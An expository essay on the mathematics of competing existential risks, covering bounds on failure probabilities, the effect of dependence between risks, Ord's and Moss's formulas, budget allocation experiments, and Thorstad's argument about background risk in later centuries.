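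We can put limits on the probability of each risk without knowing how the risks are related. The statistician Arthur Peterson published such limits in 1976, and *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) restates them. For catastrophes with a first sufficient cause, the probability of a failure is at most P. It is also at least that failure's cause share, because a catastrophe counts towards the share only if the failure occurs.

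Suppose the rows of Ord's table are cause shares of this kind and P is 16.7%. The failure probability for AI is then between 10% and 16.7%. For nuclear war it is between 0.1% and 16.7%, because something else might end human potential first in nearly all the futures where nuclear war would have done so. A small share is therefore very weak evidence that a failure is improbable.

The difference between a hazard's failure probability and its share also cannot shrink as the chosen date moves later, a restriction that Bedford and Meilijson credit to Crowder. This difference is the probability of futures in which another catastrophe comes first and this failure would have followed by the chosen date, and moving the date later cannot remove any of those futures. Suppose a hazard has a share of 2% and a failure probability of 5% by 2050. If its share by 2100 is 6%, its failure probability by then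 must be at least 9%, whereas Peterson's limits alone would allow it to be as low as 6%.

### What records of causes cannot reveal

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that even unlimited data of the following kind would not narrow these ranges to a single answer. Suppose a laboratory has recorded the age and cause of death of so many animals that it knows exactly how often each cause kills at each age. Tsiatis showed that some set of independent causes would produce the same record, whatever the true relationship between the causes.

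We construct these independent causes by dividing the rate of deaths from each cause at a given age by the proportion of animals still alive, which gives the rate at which that cause kills the survivors. If independent causes acted at those rates, the laboratory would see exactly the same deaths at the same ages. So a model with independent causes can fit the data well without that being any evidence that the causes are independent. Tsiatis noted that researchers often expressed satisfaction at such a fit.

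Assuming that causes are independent can produce a large error. In one version of Tsiatis's example, 37% of animals exposed to only the first of two causes would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units), but a researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14%. Animals that resist one cause in this example are more vulnerable to the other, so assuming independence exaggerates the danger from each.

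When failures tend to occur together, the error goes the other way. The ten failures in the coordination example each have a share of 2.4%, and P is 23.9%. Ten independent failures with a probability of 2.7% each would give the same shares and the same total, although each failure in the example has a probability of 10.4%. Eliminating one failure would lower P by 2.1 points if the failures were independent, but by only 0.4 points in the example. A planner who knew every cause share exactly still could not tell which reduction to expect.

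*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which data on other variables overcome the problem. In medicine, these variables might include age or income, but the method also depends on assumptions about how they affect each risk. For catastrophes, the equivalent would be a record of many civilisations with different levels of coordination, which nobody has. Forecasts of each catastrophe with and without a great-power conflict are a substitute, but their accuracy depends on the forecasters' judgement.

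### When the total is high

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord works out how independent risks combine, using the example of a 10% risk and a 90% risk. The chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Eliminating the 10% risk lowers the total by 1 point, to 90%, while eliminating the 90% risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Eliminating the larger risk therefore lowers the total by 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as probable.

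The assumption of independence matters a good deal for the smaller risk, as the following table shows.

| How the two risks are related | Total | Eliminating the 10% risk saves | Eliminating the 90% risk saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |
| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| The smaller never occurs without the larger | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |

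The value of tackling the smaller risk also depends on what happens to the larger one. If other people eliminate the 90% risk, eliminating the 10% risk reduces the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points instead of 1. These complications nearly disappear when both risks are low. With independent risks of 1% and 9%, eliminating the larger reduces the probability of catastrophe 9.8 times as much as eliminating the smaller, close to the 9-to-1 ratio of their probabilities.

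Jonas Moss applies the same reasoning to careers in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*. Suppose that cause i has probability pᵢ, that the causes are independent, and that a person's career could lower pᵢ by dᵢ. The chance that the world survives is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Choosing cause i multiplies that product by

(1 − pᵢ + dᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ) = 1 + dᵢ/(1 − pᵢ),

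so the best career is the one with the highest dᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

In Moss's illustration, the probability of catastrophe is 90% from AI, 10% from biological risks and 1% from asteroids, which gives the world an 8.9% chance of survival. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.89 points, while lowering the biological risk by one point raises it by 0.10. Working on biological risk would therefore be preferable only for a person who could lower it by nine times as many percentage points as AI risk.

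A commenter asked whether it was reasonable to treat uncertainties about the risks as independent, since some, such as uncertainty about the chance of recovering after a collapse, affect several risks at once. Moss replied that they often will be independent, because uncertainty about the risk from AI probably has little to do with uncertainty about the risk from pandemics. But Moss's formula can be wrong when the failures themselves are connected. In the coordination example, eliminating one failure should multiply the chance of survival by 1.12 according to the formula, but it actually multiplies that chance by only 1.005.

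### How to divide a budget

A government or foundation can work on several risks at once. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derived the best way to divide a fixed budget among independent risks when each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. Under the best plan, money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to improvement per dollar. Once that ratio has risen to match the next lowest, further money is split between the two risks.

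For example, suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 40% and 60%, a million dollars adds one percentage point to either, and the budget is 30 million. The best plan is to spend 25 million on the first risk and 5 million on the second, which brings both to 65% and the chance of surviving both to 42.25%. An equal division gives 41.25%, which is only slightly worse, but the loss can be larger when the risks are more unequal.

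The principle can be counterintuitive. Elga and colleagues point out that if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

Elga and colleagues ran three versions of an experiment in which a total of 2,072 people divided a budget among three risks. On average, participants divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling them how much spending the full budget on each risk would multiply the chance of surviving it did not help. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on overall risk, so that they don't have to compare individual projects. The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better.

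Real spending usually has diminishing returns, which favours spreading the money more widely. *A critique of The Precipice* discusses Ord's rule for this situation, which is that the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total if all risks are equally tractable (equally easy to reduce) or if nobody knows which are more tractable. It objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, although he admits that it is a key consideration.

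Ord's rule follows if each doubling of spending on a risk lowers P by an amount proportional to that risk's contribution. For small reductions, the contribution should then be measured by the removal effect. In the example of 10% and 90%, the larger risk would get nine times as much money as the smaller if the money were divided in proportion to probability, and 81 times as much if it were divided in proportion to removal effect. Ord's estimates are low enough that the choice of measure makes little difference if the hazards are independent, but it could matter if they share a strong common cause.

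### Risk in later centuries

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth less if another is likely to follow in the next. David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that estimates of the value of reducing one risk often ignore this background risk. He re-examines a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that spending 250 billion dollars would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that if humanity avoided extinction, a population of ten billion would continue for a million years.

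Thorstad replaces that fixed future with a constant total risk, r, in every century. For simplicity, biological and other catastrophes never occur in the same century, so r is the sum of the biological risk, b, and the rest. Ten billion people live 10¹² years of life per century between them. If the programme reduces b by 1% in this century only, the expected gain is

10¹² × 0.01b/r life-years.

Here 0.01b is the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe, and 1/r is the number of centuries, including this one, that humanity can then expect to last. This is 100 centuries if r is 1% and 5 if r is 20%. If the programme lowers b in every century, the gain is roughly proportional to 1/r² instead, so the gain is about 400 times smaller when r is 20% than when it is 1%. The table gives the cost per life-year using one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of b, 0.005% to 0.014% per century.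 They originally calculated $18 to $50.

| | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Biological risk falls this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of a life-year from the best global health programmes at about $100. In this model, very high existential risk makes work to reduce it look worse than distributing bed nets, although someone who believes the risk is that high might expect it to strengthen the case for such work.

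In Moss's model, a high risk from AI makes other work less valuable because the two catastrophes could occur in the same period. Thorstad's model doesn't allow two catastrophes in the same period, and background risk reduces the value of all prevention by shortening the future. If a one-century programme would cut any hazard by the same fraction, the model therefore ranks hazards by their cause shares. Permanently eliminating a hazard is different because it also lowers the risk in every later century, which lengthens the future. Suppose r, the total risk per century, is 20%, with 18 points from AI and 2 from pandemics. Permanently eliminating the pandemic risk extends the expected future from 5 centuries to about 5.6, while eliminating the AI risk extends it to 50. The second gain is 81 times as large, the same ratio as in Ord's example.

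These results depend heavily on r staying constant. In the discussion of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a forum post of Thorstad's argument, Joe Benton objected that humanity may be in a short dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for ten centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. A world that survives this century can then expect to last about 1,350 centuries, instead of 5 if the risk stayed at 20%. Benton discounted his estimate by a factor of 20 because he was unsure of the model. If these illustrative figures had only a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and the risk otherwise stayed at 20%, the expected length of the future would still rise to about 72 centuries.

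Thorstad answered a similar objection from another commenter by asking for reasons to expect the risk to fall, since technology drives much of it and is advancing rapidly. Thorstad wrote that assigning a probability to a safe future itself needs an argument. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a later post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes the same complaint about a critic who argued that reducing existential risk would still be far better than short-term work even if Thorstad's mathematics made it 100 times less valuable. The critic relied on some chance of an enormous future population. Even a small chance can dominate the calculation, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can justify a particular figure for it.
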